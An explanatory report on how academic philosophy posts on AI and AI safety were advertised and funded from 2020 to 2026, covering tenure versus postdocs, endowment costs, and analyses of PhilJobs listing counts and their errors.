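# Faculty posts, postdoctoral posts and outside money for philosophers working on AI safety, 2020 to 2026

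## How academic posts in philosophy are defined and paid for

Philosophers who study artificial intelligence (AI) work mostly in universities, in permanent or temporary jobs. The money for those jobs comes from university budgets, large gifts, research grants, charities concerned with the dangers of AI and, in some cases, AI companies. Between 2020 and 2026, a growing share of philosophy job advertisements mentioned AI. Over the same years, donors and companies began to pay philosophers to work on AI safety, which is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. These two developments are distinct, since a university may create a professorship in the ethics of AI without any AI safety money, and an AI safety grant may fund a job that ends after two years.

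When a department advertises for someone who works on AI, applicants need to know whether the job is permanent and who pays for it. The University of Michigan's advertisement *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* invited applications for a tenure-track position beginning in August 2026. This answers the first question but not the second, since a tenure-track salary can come from the ordinary budget or from a gift. The University of Exeter's *Postdoctoral Research Associate/Fellow* is a four-year job on a project about autonomous AI scientists, which the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, funds from 1 September 2026 to 31 August 2030.

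### Types of post

A tenure-track post is a faculty job that begins with a probationary period and leads, after a review, to a permanent appointment. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) has drafted employment standards for American universities since 1915. Its guide *Tenure* defines a tenured appointment as an indefinite one that the university can end only for cause or in extraordinary circumstances, such as a financial emergency or the closing of a whole program. The AAUP's *Beginning a Faculty Appointment* says probation should last at most seven years, with a decision by the end of the sixth. About 21 percent of the American academic workforce now has tenure.

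A fixed-term post has an end date and no promise of further employment. A postdoctoral post, or postdoc, is a fixed-term research post for someone who has recently finished a PhD, and it usually lasts one to three years. For instance, the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Fellow in Philosophy/Ethics in AI (AI and Theoretical Philosophy)* runs for three years from October 2025. Exeter's four-year post is longer than usual.

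Most of these jobs appear on PhilJobs, the main English-language site for philosophy vacancies, which the American Philosophical Association and four other institutions support. Each entry in PhilJobs' *All active job listings* carries one of four contract labels: "tenure-track or similar", "tenured, continuing or permanent", "fixed term" and "contract type open". The labels are useful, but readers still need to check the advertisement. In late 2026, PhilJobs' *Tenure-track and similar positions* included a "Lecturer (NTT)" in AI ethics under the permanent label, although NTT stands for non-tenure-track. The job has no end date and no tenure review, so this report counts it as permanent but not tenure-track. PhilJobs' *Postdocs and other limited-term teaching and research jobs* included a fixed-term "Assistant Professor of Ethics, Emerging Technologies, and the Common Good", although assistant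 professors are normally on the tenure track. It also included an open-rank post in the philosophy of AI with "Tenure Track or Tenured" in its title, because the department had left the contract type open. A bioethics post with an open contract type appeared in both lists, so adding the lists together counts it twice.

One listing can cover several vacancies, so counting listings gives a lower total than counting jobs. In mid-November 2026, PhilJobs had 278 active jobs in 217 listings. Neither figure is the number of people hired, since some searches fail.

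Every listing gives an area of specialization (AOS), which is the research field the department wants, and an area of competence (AOC), which is a field the new hire should be able to teach but need not publish in.

*Philosophy Job Market*, an archive on the professional news site Daily Nous, divides the hiring year into a "primary" cycle in the fall and a "secondary" one from January to June. On 1 December 2026, PhilJobs' tenure-track list had 96 entries, 85 of them posted since the start of September. The true concentration is a little weaker, because some earlier advertisements will have expired and dropped off the list. People hired in one fall usually start the next fall. Grant-funded research jobs don't follow this cycle, because hiring starts when the money arrives. The University of Edinburgh advertised a two-year philosophy post, *Postdoctoral Research Associate* (2026), on 15 April,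 with applications due five days later and a start in May. A count taken in November will therefore include most of the year's tenure-track posts but miss many postdocs.

### Recurring money and grant money

A university can promise someone a salary until retirement only if it expects to have the money every year. That money comes from the operating budget, which is funded by tuition and, at public universities, state funds, or from an endowment, a gift that the university invests and keeps, spending only part of the yearly return. The *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments*, a survey of 657 colleges, universities and related foundations, found that 11 percent of regular endowment payouts went to endowed faculty positions and 47 percent to student financial aid.

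The size of the gift needed for a permanent post depends first on the salary. Middle Tennessee State University's *Faculty Market Salary Study Methodology, 2025-26* (2026) compares pay at 57 peer universities, most of them public. In philosophy and religious studies, the average salary for 2024-25 was $73,281 for an assistant professor, the usual entry rank, and $105,407 for a full professor. Employers also pay an average of $13,281 toward retirement and $15,034 toward medical insurance for each covered full-time faculty member, according to the AAUP's *The Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession, 2025-26* (2026). Salary and benefits together cost about $101,600 a year for the assistant professor and $133,700 for the full professor. These totals are rough, because the benefit figures are averages over all ranks and disciplines and are probably too high for a junior philosopher.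 The totals also leave out payroll taxes, research funds and office space.

The endowment needed for a post is its yearly cost divided by the share of the fund that the university spends each year. NACUBO and Commonfund found an average effective spending rate of 4.9 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. Some universities plan on less. The University at Buffalo, for example, uses about 4 percent in its *Naming Opportunities*. The institutions they surveyed earned an average of 7.7 percent a year over ten years. They spend less than that because a salary has to rise with prices for decades, and the payout can rise with it only if part of the return stays in the fund.

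| Post | Yearly cost | Endowment at 4.9% payout | Endowment at 4% payout | Two years' cost, no endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor, average pay | $101,600 | $2.07 million | $2.54 million | $203,000 |
| Full professor, average pay | $133,700 | $2.73 million | $3.34 million | $267,000 |
| Illustrative post at a better-paying university | $150,000 | $3.06 million | $3.75 million | $300,000 |

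At a payout of 4.5 percent, between the two rates in the table, the illustrative post needs an endowment of about $3.3 million. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Standard on Endowment Types Gift Minimums* sets a higher price of $5 million for an "Eminent Professorship", the only endowed professorship there that can create and fully fund a new senior position. At a 4.9 percent payout, $5 million yields $245,000 a year, so the university evidently expects to pay the holder more than the average philosopher earns at Middle Tennessee's peers. A "Distinguished Professorship" at $2 million goes to someone who already holds a faculty post, and a "Term Professorship" at $1 million typically passes to a new holder after three to five years.

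A grant, by contrast, is a fixed sum for a stated purpose and period. The university hires someone for that period, and the post ends unless someone else takes over the funding. Typically a professor wins the grant and hires a postdoc to work on the project, as at Exeter. Sometimes the advertisement names the funder. King's College London (2026) recruited a postdoc in technical AI safety with a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker on AI risk that became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. That job was in informatics, and a philosopher would have had little chance of getting it, but grants can fund philosophy postdocs in the same way.

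A postdoc costs much less than an endowment. Edinburgh offered £41,064 to £48,822 a year, or about £82,000 to £98,000 in salary over the 24 months, before the employer's contributions. If a postdoc cost as much per year as the assistant professor in the table, two years would cost about $203,000, about a tenth of the $2.07 million needed to endow the professorship. This is only an illustration, since American postdocs often earn less than that.

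A donor with that $2.07 million can endow one assistant professorship or pay for ten two-year postdocs at once. The postdocs would provide twenty years of work within two years, which the professorship would take two decades to match. The endowment is the better buy for a donor who wants a philosophy department to study AI in 2060, but it is very slow for one who believes the most important decisions about AI will come within ten years, since it would provide only ten years of work by then. Buffalo offers donors a similar choice. They can name a chair permanently for $1.5 million, or for a limited term, typically five years or more, at $60,000 a year, so a five-year term costs $300,000.

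Tenure gives such a donor a second reason to hesitate. The AAUP describes tenure's main purpose as protecting academic freedom, so a tenured professor hired to work on AI safety may switch to another subject, such as Kant. A postdoc on a funded project is expected to work on the project's topic while the funding lasts.

There are also good arguments for funding permanent posts. Ten suitable postdoctoral candidates may not exist in any one year. A professor supervises doctoral students and shapes what a department teaches, and many postdocs will leave the field if they have no permanent jobs to move into. A donor can also fund a permanent post for a fraction of the endowment price by paying the first years of a tenure-track salary, if the university agrees to take it over later. The arithmetic gives donors with short horizons a reason to favour temporary posts, but it isn't evidence of any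 particular donor's motives.

### Sorting advertisements by subject

"AI" in a job advertisement can refer to quite different kinds of research. AI safety includes questions such as whether a system trained to pursue a goal would resist attempts to switch it off. Alignment, the part of safety most often mentioned by name, is the problem of getting a system's goals to match what people intend. AI ethics deals with moral questions about how people build and use AI, such as whether a bank may refuse a loan based on a program that no one can explain. Philosophy of AI, the widest term, covers both of these fields along with questions about minds and knowledge, such as whether a language model understands anything or whether a scientist should believe a result that only a machine has checked. A philosopher can work on all of them, and many do, but a department that wants an ethicist of medical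 software is not looking for someone in AI safety.

The sorting rule therefore has three groups, and an advertisement goes into the narrowest one that its wording supports.

Safety advertisements are those that name AI safety or alignment. The PhilJobs tenure-track list for 1 December 2026 had one job whose AOS did so, an assistant or associate professorship in "AI Ethics or Safety". PhilJobs also had a postdoc in Embedded EthiCS, a type of program that brings philosophers into computer science courses, and the postdoc's fields included "AI Safety & Governance". Even counting only these advertisements overstates the demand for safety researchers, because either job could go to someone who has never worked on safety.

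Ethics and philosophy advertisements name AI ethics or philosophy of AI as the field and do not mention safety. Examples are "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" and "Philosophical Issues raised by AI or related technologies". The University of Southern California's *Open Rank, Tenured or Tenure-Track Faculty Position in Philosophy*, for a start in August 2026, is a harder case. It listed philosophy of AI as the area of specialization and asked for work on AI interpretability, AI psychology or AI governance. Interpretability, the attempt to find out what goes on inside a trained model, is a standard part of safety research, so the department could well have hired a safety researcher. The advertisement still belongs in this group because the rule depends on wording, and it used neither "safety" nor "alignment" for the field. This group will therefore include some safety work.

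Mixed advertisements list AI among several acceptable fields. A year earlier, the same department at the University of Southern California advertised for an *Assistant Professor of Philosophy* in applied ethics, normative ethics, moral psychology, philosophy of law or philosophy of AI. Whether that was an AI job depends on who was hired. Advertisements that mention AI only as an area of competence also count as mixed. For example, a 2026 search in epistemology listed philosophy of AI as one of five fields the new hire might teach.

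The AOS field alone is not enough to sort posts. Michigan's was "Open", though the job was in the philosophy of AI, and Exeter's was "Open" too, so a search of AOS fields would miss both. Searching for "AI" anywhere also picks up irrelevant posts, such as a cluster in "AI for Modeling the Physical World and Living Systems", which was on the same site but not in philosophy.

### Sorting posts by what outside money paid for

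The second rule divides money from outside the university, whether from a philanthropist, a grantmaker or a company, into money that paid the salary, money that paid for something else connected with the post, and money that only raised demand.

Salary money is the clearest case, and the best evidence for it is a statement from the university or the funder, such as those from Exeter and King's College London. A donor's name in a job title is weaker evidence, because it shows that someone gave money but not that the gift covers the salary. A family gift very probably pays for the "Dalal Family Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Ethics", which PhilJobs listed in 2026. But at Buffalo, the income from a named chair supplements the holder's salary and research budget beyond the core support that the university provides.

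Even when outside money pays the whole salary, the post might have existed without it. A department that already planned to hire an ethicist may use a gift to pay for the position and spend its own funds elsewhere. The strongest evidence that a gift added a post is a commitment to create a new one, such as the commitment attached to the $5 million professorship at UNC-Chapel Hill.

Some funding supports a post without covering its basic salary, by paying for research budgets, salary supplements, conferences, visiting fellowships, institutes and buildings. The Oxford fellowship belongs to the Institute for Ethics in AI, whose planned home is the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities. The building is named after a donor, but that does not establish who pays the fellow. Such support can still matter a great deal, because a university may find it easier to hire in a field that already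 has an institute.

Demand is the loosest connection between AI companies and academic posts. AI companies hire philosophers, newspapers write about it, students sign up for courses on AI, and a dean then funds a lecturer from tuition. Daily Nous has kept a list of philosophers working in or with AI firms since March 2026, and departments read it. The companies may have influenced the dean's decision without paying anything toward the post. Because this explanation fits nearly any academic AI post created since 2022, this report counts a post under demand only if someone involved in the decision has given that reason. If nobody has named a payer or a reason, the report lists the payer as unknown, although the university's own budget is the most likely source for a tenure-track post.

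## What job advertisements show, 2020 to 2026

Most of what is known about the growth of AI jobs in philosophy comes from a count by Charles Lassiter, a philosopher at Gonzaga University who has analysed PhilJobs listings for years. He searched the listings for AI in June 2026 and found that AI-related posts rose from roughly 1 percent of all advertised jobs in 2013 to 16 percent in 2025 (Lassiter 2026, *AI in the philosophy job market*). The share peaked in 2020, then dropped, and did not recover until 2023. His figure for 2026 covers only about five months.

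People have sometimes overinterpreted these percentages. They cover every kind of AI-related job, from the ethics of robots to the philosophy of language models, and the proportion in AI safety is unknown. They also rise when departments advertise fewer jobs in other fields, even if the number of AI jobs stays the same.

### How Lassiter counted

Lassiter used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to search PhilJobs advertisements for mentions of AI and related terms such as machine learning, neural networks, robotics and language models. An advertisement for a professorship in AI ethics counts the same as one that lists AI among five acceptable fields.

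Lassiter doesn't explain what the model did. Meyvis (2026) complained about this in *AI and the job market for philosophers*, a blog post written three weeks later. If Lassiter matched keywords, a few lines of ordinary code would have been enough. If the model judged whether each advertisement was really about AI, readers need to know how. Meyvis also recommended a more powerful model than "Sonnet 3.6", which is not the version Lassiter names. He also suggested that a person label the couple of hundred advertisements from 2026 by hand, which is good advice whichever model is used.

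Lassiter's account of his errors suggests that he found advertisements by matching keywords. He says the matching was less precise for the early years, and that he missed some advertisements because their wording was not on his list. One of the missing phrases was "trustworthy AI", which is odd because a search for "AI" should have found it. Perhaps he did not search for the abbreviation alone, or did not search the full text of each advertisement. His 2026 search is a clear improvement on his 2023 script, which searched only the specialization field, and only for "AI" in capitals, so it would have missed a job in "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence".

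### Whether the errors cancel

Lassiter checked both for advertisements wrongly included in his AI set and for ones wrongly left out. He estimates that about 11 percent of the advertisements in the set have no real connection with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of rates that the sample leaves plausible) of 6 to 19 percent. He would get an interval of that width by reading 100 advertisements and finding 11 mistakes. He had already removed 27 confirmed mistakes. Fifteen of these came from Wake Forest University, which suggests that the university repeated a standard phrase that triggered the search. Fifteen mistaken inclusions would matter a great deal in a year like 2013, when 1 percent of the market was probably about five jobs.

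He also estimates that the search missed AI jobs at a rate of about 2 percent (interval 1 to 4 percent). A supplementary search found 32 of them, and he thinks another 100 to 280 remain unfound across the period. He treats these misses as a minor effect that partly offsets the false positives, and puts the uncertainty for any one year at 10 to 15 percent.

The 11 percent is a share of the advertisements that the search flagged, probably several hundred, and the 2 percent is a share of the thousands it did not flag. If 4 percent of the unflagged advertisements comes to 280, there must be about 7,000 of them. Older figures in *Philosophy Job Market Report for January-June 2024* (Lassiter 2024) roughly agree. Its ten-year averages add up to 302 fixed-term and 217 tenure-track advertisements a year, or about 6,700 over thirteen years. The true pool may be larger. PhilJobs had 14,108 jobs in its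 database in spring 2026, which would be about 10,000 listings at the site's ratio of jobs to listings at the time (155 to 110).

If there were 7,000 advertisements in all, the smaller figure, and the AI share rose evenly from 1 to 16 percent, the average share would be 8.5 percent and the search would have flagged about 600 advertisements. Of those, 11 percent, or 66, would be false positives. Of the remaining 6,400, 2 percent, or 128, would be genuine AI jobs that the search missed. Misses would therefore outnumber false positives by about two to one, and the real total would be about 660. The search would have missed nearly a fifth of the real AI jobs. This miss rate is much higher than 2 percent because the 2 percent is a share of the unflagged advertisements, not of the AI jobs.

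The low end of Lassiter's range for missed advertisements is 100. To produce that many false positives, the search would have had to flag more than 900 advertisements, an average of 13 percent of the market over a period when the share began at 1 percent. His intervals still allow false positives and misses to cancel out, if the false positive rate was near 19 percent and the miss rate near 1 percent, but that isn't the most likely case.

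For 2025 taken alone, they do cancel. The table applies his central error rates to 1,000 advertisements at different levels of AI hiring.

| AI advertisements flagged, per 1,000 | Wrongly flagged (11%) | Missed (2% of the rest) | Corrected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the 2013 level) | 1 | 20 | 29 |
| 40 | 4 | 19 | 55 |
| 100 | 11 | 18 | 107 |
| 160 (the 2025 level) | 18 | 17 | 159 |

The break-even share is about 15 percent, close to the 2025 figure. Even at the extremes of both intervals, the corrected share for 2025 stays between 14 and 18 percent, so Lassiter's margin of 10 to 15 percent is about right for that year. The margin is far too narrow for the years when AI jobs were rare, because a small percentage of a large pool can exceed everything the search found.

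The table applies the same error rates to every year, but Lassiter believes that the false positives cluster between 2013 and 2018. The misses probably cluster later, since few departments would have put "explainability" in an advertisement in 2013. If so, the early shares were lower than the table shows and the recent ones a little higher. In either case, AI's share grew several times over, since even a rise from 2.9 to 15.9 percent is more than fivefold.

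### The 2020 peak

Lassiter attributes the 2020 peak to heavy press coverage of OpenAI's launch of GPT-3, an early large language model, and to the pandemic's disruption of hiring. The pandemic explains much more of the peak.

Daily Nous' *Much Fewer Academic Philosophy Jobs Advertised This Season* (2020), using an earlier analysis by Lassiter, reported 126 jobs on PhilJobs by the start of November, against 267 at the same point in 2019 and 270 in 2018. Tenure-track advertisements had fallen by 73 percent, while postdoc advertisements had hardly declined. If departments and research projects had posted 20 AI jobs by November in both 2019 and 2020, the AI share of advertised jobs would have risen from 7.5 percent to 16 percent.

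The effect over the calendar year was smaller, because universities had posted some of the spring advertisements before the pandemic closed campuses. Lassiter's averages for a normal year are about 190 tenure-track and fixed-term advertisements from January to June and about 330 from July to December. If only the July to December figure halved, the total would drop from roughly 520 to 355, and the share of AI jobs would rise by nearly half even if their number stayed the same. Lassiter also noted, in *the job market is back baby*, that by December 2020 postdoc advertisements were not far behind their 2018 level.

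When hiring recovered in 2021 and 2022, the number of AI posts stayed the same, by Lassiter's account, and their share fell because other jobs had returned. GPT-3 therefore explains little of the hiring pattern. Departments usually need months to get a new post approved, so any surge in hiring caused by GPT-3 should have appeared in the 2021 advertisements, but the AI share was falling by then. GPT-3 may have added a few posts in 2020, on top of the pandemic effect. Measuring growth from 2020 understates how far AI hiring has risen since, because the AI share was inflated that year.

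### The recovery from 2023, and Meyvis's objection

In the fall of 2023, Daily Nous' *The Demand for "AI & Philosophy" Hires & Expertise* reported more than 20 PhilJobs advertisements that season with AI as an area of specialization or competence. Lassiter (2023) sorted the fall 2022 advertisements by specialization and found three in AI ethics, two in ethics and technology and five in philosophy of technology. He put other AI jobs, without stating how many, in a miscellaneous group under philosophy of science.

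The counts of three and twenty are not directly comparable. Lassiter's tally left out areas of competence, which Daily Nous included, and most of the jobs he found in neighbouring fields could have gone to someone who works on AI. The Daily Nous figure is also a minimum for an unfinished season. If about 270 advertisements had appeared by then, as in early November of 2018 and 2019, 20 would be 7 or 8 percent of them, about half of Lassiter's 2025 share. This is a rough but independent sign that AI hiring was already substantial in 2023.

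Meyvis doubts that it grew much afterwards. He points to Lassiter's own chart of yearly numbers and argues that the share of AI jobs rose from 2023 to 2025 because total jobs fell while the number of AI jobs did not increase. Invented round numbers show how different changes in the job counts can produce the same percentage.

| | All advertisements | AI advertisements | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
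| 2023 | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| 2025, if only the total changed | 375 | 60 | 16% |
| 2025, if both changed | 500 | 80 | 16% |
| 2025, if only AI hiring changed | 600 | 96 | 16% |

Meyvis's reading matches the second row, although the real fall may have been less steep. Job listings in history give some evidence of whether academic hiring was shrinking. The American Historical Association listed 425 positions in its career center in 2024–25, 16 percent fewer than the year before, and tenured and tenure-track positions fell by 20 percent. If philosophy jobs also fell by 16 percent while the number of AI jobs stayed constant, a 10 percent AI share would rise only to about 12 percent. To reach 16 percent, the share would have had to start at a little over 13 percent, which is possible given that Lassiter puts the recovery from the post-2020 dip in 2023. A shrinking market can therefore account for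 the whole rise if the 2023 share was already fairly high, but only for part of it otherwise.

The objection matters little to job applicants. On Meyvis's reading, a philosopher of AI had about as many openings in 2025 as in 2023, while a specialist in ancient philosophy probably had fewer. A percentage is a good measure of the preference departments showed when they kept their AI searches and cut others. But the objection matters a great deal to whether donors and companies created posts that would not otherwise have existed. If the number of AI jobs was flat for two years, it is hard to argue that outside money was adding many of them. However, funders might have paid for new postdocs while universities cut their own AI posts, and the total would not show either change.

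The data for 2026, which cover only five months, have caused the most confusion. The philosopher Brian Leiter wrote on his blog that "more than 20% of job ads now mention AI" and predicted that many appointments would be weak because few philosophers have real expertise in the area. Meyvis objected that the figure was partial. He was also less pessimistic about the appointments, arguing that almost nobody in any discipline yet has the full range of knowledge the subject needs.

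The mix of advertised posts also changes with the season. On Lassiter's ten-year averages, January to June brings 157 fixed-term and 33 tenure-track advertisements, while July to December brings 145 fixed-term and 184 tenure-track. A share from early 2026 therefore describes a market of mostly fixed-term posts, and it should be compared with the same months of 2025 rather than the whole year. The 2025 figure of 16 percent is the latest for a complete year and is safer to quote.

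### Tenure-track posts and postdocs

Lassiter takes the kinds of job on offer as strong evidence that departments see AI as a long-term investment, since they are training postdocs and hiring tenure-track faculty. By his count, junior posts have made up more than half of AI-related positions since 2015, and 2016 was the last complete year in which fixed-term posts had a larger share than tenure-track ones.

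His "junior" group includes postdocs, whose posts usually depend on a grant. Growth in the junior total could come entirely from postdocs, in which case it would show only that funders were interested in AI for a few years.

The comparison between tenure-track and fixed-term posts is better evidence, but its meaning depends on how Lassiter counted postdocs. His 2023 script defined "junior" as junior faculty plus postdocs and then split the group by contract type, which would put most postdocs under fixed-term. If he did the same in 2026, tenure-track AI posts have outnumbered all temporary junior AI posts, postdocs included, in every complete year since 2017. That would be striking, because fixed-term advertisements outnumber tenure-track ones in the market as a whole and have been growing faster. But his 2026 text lists tenure-track, fixed-term and postdoc as separate kinds of junior post.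 If he counted postdocs separately, the fixed-term group contains only temporary faculty jobs, and the result is much less striking.

Even in an ordinary year, counting postdocs can change whether tenure-track or temporary posts are more common. For all philosophy jobs in the 2018–19 cycle, Lassiter (2020), in *2018-2019 job cycle*, counted about 110 tenure-track and 65 fixed-term posts for junior faculty, and about 70 postdocs. Including the postdocs brings the temporary total to about 135, which is more than the number of tenure-track posts. The same could be true of the AI jobs, so until someone separates the postdocs, it is only a reasonable guess that departments are investing for the long term.

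Lassiter had seen the growth in postdocs before he looked at AI. His *2023 Philosophy Primary Job Cycle Report* (2024) found that postdoc openings across all of philosophy had grown faster over ten years than fixed-term junior faculty posts. He suggested that philosophers might be winning more grants, or that foundations and donors might be funding postdocs in departments, but said he didn't really know. Tenure-track hiring was much flatter. The report found no growth since 2014 in tenure-track jobs for junior faculty advertised between July and December, though there was an upward trend if 2020 was left out.

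Even a tenure-track advertisement that names AI may be weak evidence of a department's interests. In the comments on the Daily Nous post, Nick Byrd described getting a tenure-track job whose advertised areas included the ethics of artificial intelligence, although he had no publications on AI. He suggested that some schools can get a new philosophy position approved only by presenting it to administrators as an AI post. Shay Allen Logan similarly guessed that a dean would be far more receptive to a hire in something close to AI than to one in almost any other philosophical specialty, and that much of this hiring would not happen otherwise. Catherine Stinson tells graduating students that many such advertisements probably reflect what the administration wants, and advises them to get one line about AI on their CV and apply.

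These are three people's impressions, and only Byrd's rests on his own hiring. If they are right, many AI posts are additional in the limited sense that the topic persuaded a university to spend its own money on a philosopher it would not otherwise have hired. It would also mean that an advertisement naming AI can lead to a hire who mostly works on something else.

Others expect the hiring to level off. The editor of Daily Nous, introducing its version of Lassiter's *AI in the Philosophy Job Market*, described much of the activity as "catch-up" that would bring AI level with other applied fields such as bioethics. Regina Rini had also compared AI with bioethics in the 2023 discussion. Universities hired quickly in bioethics in the 1970s, when organ transplants and in vitro fertilization were in the news, and some of the people they hired were not fully qualified at the start. Demand later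 settled at about one specialist in each large department. Rini expected a shortage of trained philosophers of AI to last about five years. On this view, hiring will slow even though the posts are permanent, because a department that filled its AI post in 2025 has no reason to advertise another in 2027.

### What PhilJobs leaves out

The United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong stand out in Lassiter's data. The American lead is unsurprising, since the American Philosophical Association supports PhilJobs. The other two are small, but their universities do much of their recruiting in English and so have a reason to use the site. Lassiter warns that he has no information on how often universities outside the English-speaking world advertise there. German or French universities could be hiring just as many philosophers of AI through national systems without appearing in his figures. He did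 not search the pan-European site Jobs in Philosophy or the equivalent sites for Africa and India, partly because of language barriers. A ranking by number of AI advertisements also reflects the size of each country's job market as well as its interest in AI.

PhilJobs also misses some domestic jobs. Arvan noted in *Where The Jobs Were In 2019-20* that a good number of philosophy jobs may appear only on sites such as HigherEdJobs. One reader of Lassiter's analysis suggested adding the archive of PHILOS-L, a long-running philosophy mailing list. Missing posts are a particular concern for AI, because a philosopher may be hired by a computer science department or policy institute that did not advertise to philosophers. Undercounting does not necessarily distort the trend, but it would if such jobs had become more or less common over time.

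Lassiter's figures also describe advertisements, although he sometimes calls them hires. PhilJobs collects reports of appointments, which researchers can download through its *Data feed*. Matching these reports to the AI advertisements would show how many of the posts went to people who work on AI. The matches would be incomplete, however, because not everyone reports a new job. Lassiter called the appointment data "timely but gappy" for this reason in *junior placements from philjobs*.

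### AI safety, and the fall of 2026

None of these counts separates AI safety from the rest of AI. Lassiter's search counts a postdoc on AI alignment and a lectureship in the ethics of medical robots together, and his appendix sorts the AI advertisements into established specializations such as ethics, mind, logic and the philosophy of computation. The only overlap he measured in detail was with the philosophy of technology, which about 14 percent of the AI advertisements also mentioned. *Daily Nous* also counted AI as a whole. *US Philosophy Job Market Analytics* (2026), an online tracker, had recorded 96 American jobs in seven weeks by mid-April. It tracks fields that cut across the usual categories, such as feminist philosophy and philosophy of law, but not AI.

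The 16 percent is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of philosophy jobs in AI safety in 2025, and the real share is probably far lower. PhilJobs' tenure-track list for 1 December 2026 has one safety job among 96 entries. That sample is too small to support an estimate, and it excludes postdocs, which safety money is more likely to fund.

One person could perhaps make a proper count for 2025 in a day or two by reading every advertisement that Lassiter's AI search flagged, which is about 80, or 16 percent of a market of about 500. This would be better than the method Lassiter used for philosophy of technology, which was to check a random 50 unflagged advertisements from each year and project the result to the rest. That method works badly for something as rare as AI safety. If 1 percent of advertisements were about it, there would be about a 60 percent chance that a sample of 50 contained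 none.

No comparable total for the fall 2026 season has appeared either. Lassiter published his analyses of the fall 2022 and fall 2023 seasons in the following January and February, so a count of the 2026 season on the same schedule would come out in early 2027. Tenure-track hiring in the field continues. Baylor University's *Assistant to Associate Professor, Tenure-Track* (2026), posted in August, is for a specialist in the ethics of technology and artificial intelligence to start in August 2027. But one advertisement cannot show whether the AI share is still rising, and the early 2026 figure of more than 20 percent will be hard to judge until the total includes the fall's tenure-track searches.

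## Tenure-track and permanent posts: who advertised, who was hired, who paid

The fall 2026 hiring season is too recent for a full count, but two snapshots of PhilJobs, from mid-October and mid-November, show what kinds of permanent jobs departments were offering. The one closest to AI safety, a tenure-track job in "AI Ethics or Safety", appeared on 15 October with a deadline of 1 December. Neither the university nor the source of the salary has been identified.

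Between 22 September and 11 November, PhilJobs carried at least 28 other advertisements that mentioned AI for jobs that were, or could turn out to be, permanent. Of the 29, 24 were labelled tenure-track, three were labelled tenured or continuing, and two left the contract type open. The true number is probably higher, because some advertisements will have expired before either snapshot.

Only the 15 October post counts as a safety advertisement under the first sorting rule. Another 20 belong in the ethics and philosophy group because they made AI the field of the job or a compulsory part of it. The remaining eight are mixed, including a bioethics post that accepted philosophy of AI as one of three areas of competence and a post on consciousness that accepted AI as one of several relevant sciences. A stricter reader would move three or four of the 20 into the mixed group, including a job in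 the philosophy of language that also required research bearing on AI.

### How a department gets a post

Permanent posts often open when a professor retires or leaves. The department asks the dean for permission to hire a successor, and it may ask for someone in a different field. Carnegie Mellon University, while looking for a new head of its philosophy department, told applicants to expect several hires to replace retiring faculty, along with chances to contribute to university-wide initiatives on AI and other topics. A department in this position can hire a philosopher of AI without new money by advertising a retired colleague's post as one in AI. The retired colleague's field then has one job fewer, and AI's share of advertisements rises without any outside funding.

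Other posts originate above the department. The University of Michigan described its 2025 philosophy post as part of a cluster of four new AI-related positions, with the others in linguistics, psychology and psychiatry. All four hires can affiliate with the university's institute for cognitive science. Four departments are unlikely to arrive at such a plan separately, so a dean or provost probably coordinated it. Rice University advertised for an *Assistant Professor, Ethics of Technology and Artificial Intelligence* to help lead a growing university initiative in the ethics of new technologies. Baylor University's *Assistant or Associate Professor of Philosophy, Tenure-Track* is meant to work with university-wide initiatives as well as teach in the department. Both universities already had broader plans for technology ethics and wanted a philosopher to work on them.

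Where there is no such plan, the department has to argue for the post. In a 2023 Daily Nous discussion, Shay Allen Logan guessed that a dean would be much more receptive to an AI hire than to almost any other. A pseudonymous commenter, "Gorm", wrote in the same discussion that administrators at some state colleges will not open a new position if existing faculty claim they can cover the topic, because that saves the college money.

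Gorm was replying in a discussion that Richard Yetter Chappell started by asking why administrators seemed interested only in new hires. Universities could instead give their own ethicists research leave and other support to learn about AI. A year's leave costs about one year's salary, while a tenure-track hire may cost thirty. But an ethicist who volunteers to retrain weakens the department's case for hiring another colleague. If Gorm is right, departments have a reason to say that none of their staff can teach AI, even when someone could learn to in a year or two. Gorm named no college, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

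Once the dean agrees to a post, the department writes the advertisement, and many departments keep it broad. The University of Miami's *Assistant or Associate Professor*, posted in October 2025, had "Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence" as its specialization, but the department welcomed candidates from a variety of subfields. The London School of Economics' *Assistant Professor*, for September 2026, was open to any field as long as the candidate had "a substantial research connection" to AI. A logician or a political philosopher could have applied for either job. Broad wording suits a department that has promised its dean an AI post but suspects that few specialists will apply.

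Other job advertisements were more specific. Florida International University's *Assistant Professor, Associate Professor, Professor* listed AI ethics as the specialization, and the University of South Carolina's *The Department of Philosophy is hiring in Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* announced a tenure-track assistant professorship in that field. The University of Southern California narrowed its hiring from five acceptable fields to philosophy of AI alone within about a year, with an open-rank job posted on 6 January (USC 2026).

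Hong Kong, which stood out in Lassiter's data, uses a slightly different kind of tenure track. The University of Hong Kong advertised a post in the ethics of AI, *Professor/Associate Professor on tenure terms or tenure-track Assistant Professor in Philosophy*, to start in August or September 2026. An assistant professor there begins on a three-year contract, with possible renewal and consideration for tenure before the appointment ends. In late September 2026, PhilJobs listed a job with the same title, a deadline in Hong Kong time and "Interest in pursuing Ethics of AI" among its requirements. The employer was almost certainly the same university, and either the first search had not filled the post or the department wanted a second person. The names of any philosophers hired for these posts are unconfirmed.

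### Administrators' reasons

The editor of Daily Nous attributed the hiring in 2023 to administrators who wanted departments to use the popularity of AI to attract students and research money. Commenters gave another reason, that administrators follow the news. All this testimony comes from philosophers and students, and much of it is anonymous.

The most detailed account of enrolment comes from someone who signed as "NDA signer" and had worked for years at a small college, mostly as head of its philosophy program. The writer said that almost none of the administrators had ever been academics, so they looked for disciplines that were appearing in the mass media. They were also preoccupied with enrolment and assumed that they could sell prospective students anything in the news. The college eventually closed the philosophy program and eliminated the writer's job. Had the program survived,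 the writer expected to have spent that semester in a meeting about an AI-related certificate run with the college's computing programs. The writer may well be bitter, and conceded that larger universities probably work differently. A certificate also needs no new philosopher if existing staff can teach it. The account is better evidence of what interests administrators at small colleges than of why Michigan or Miami hired.

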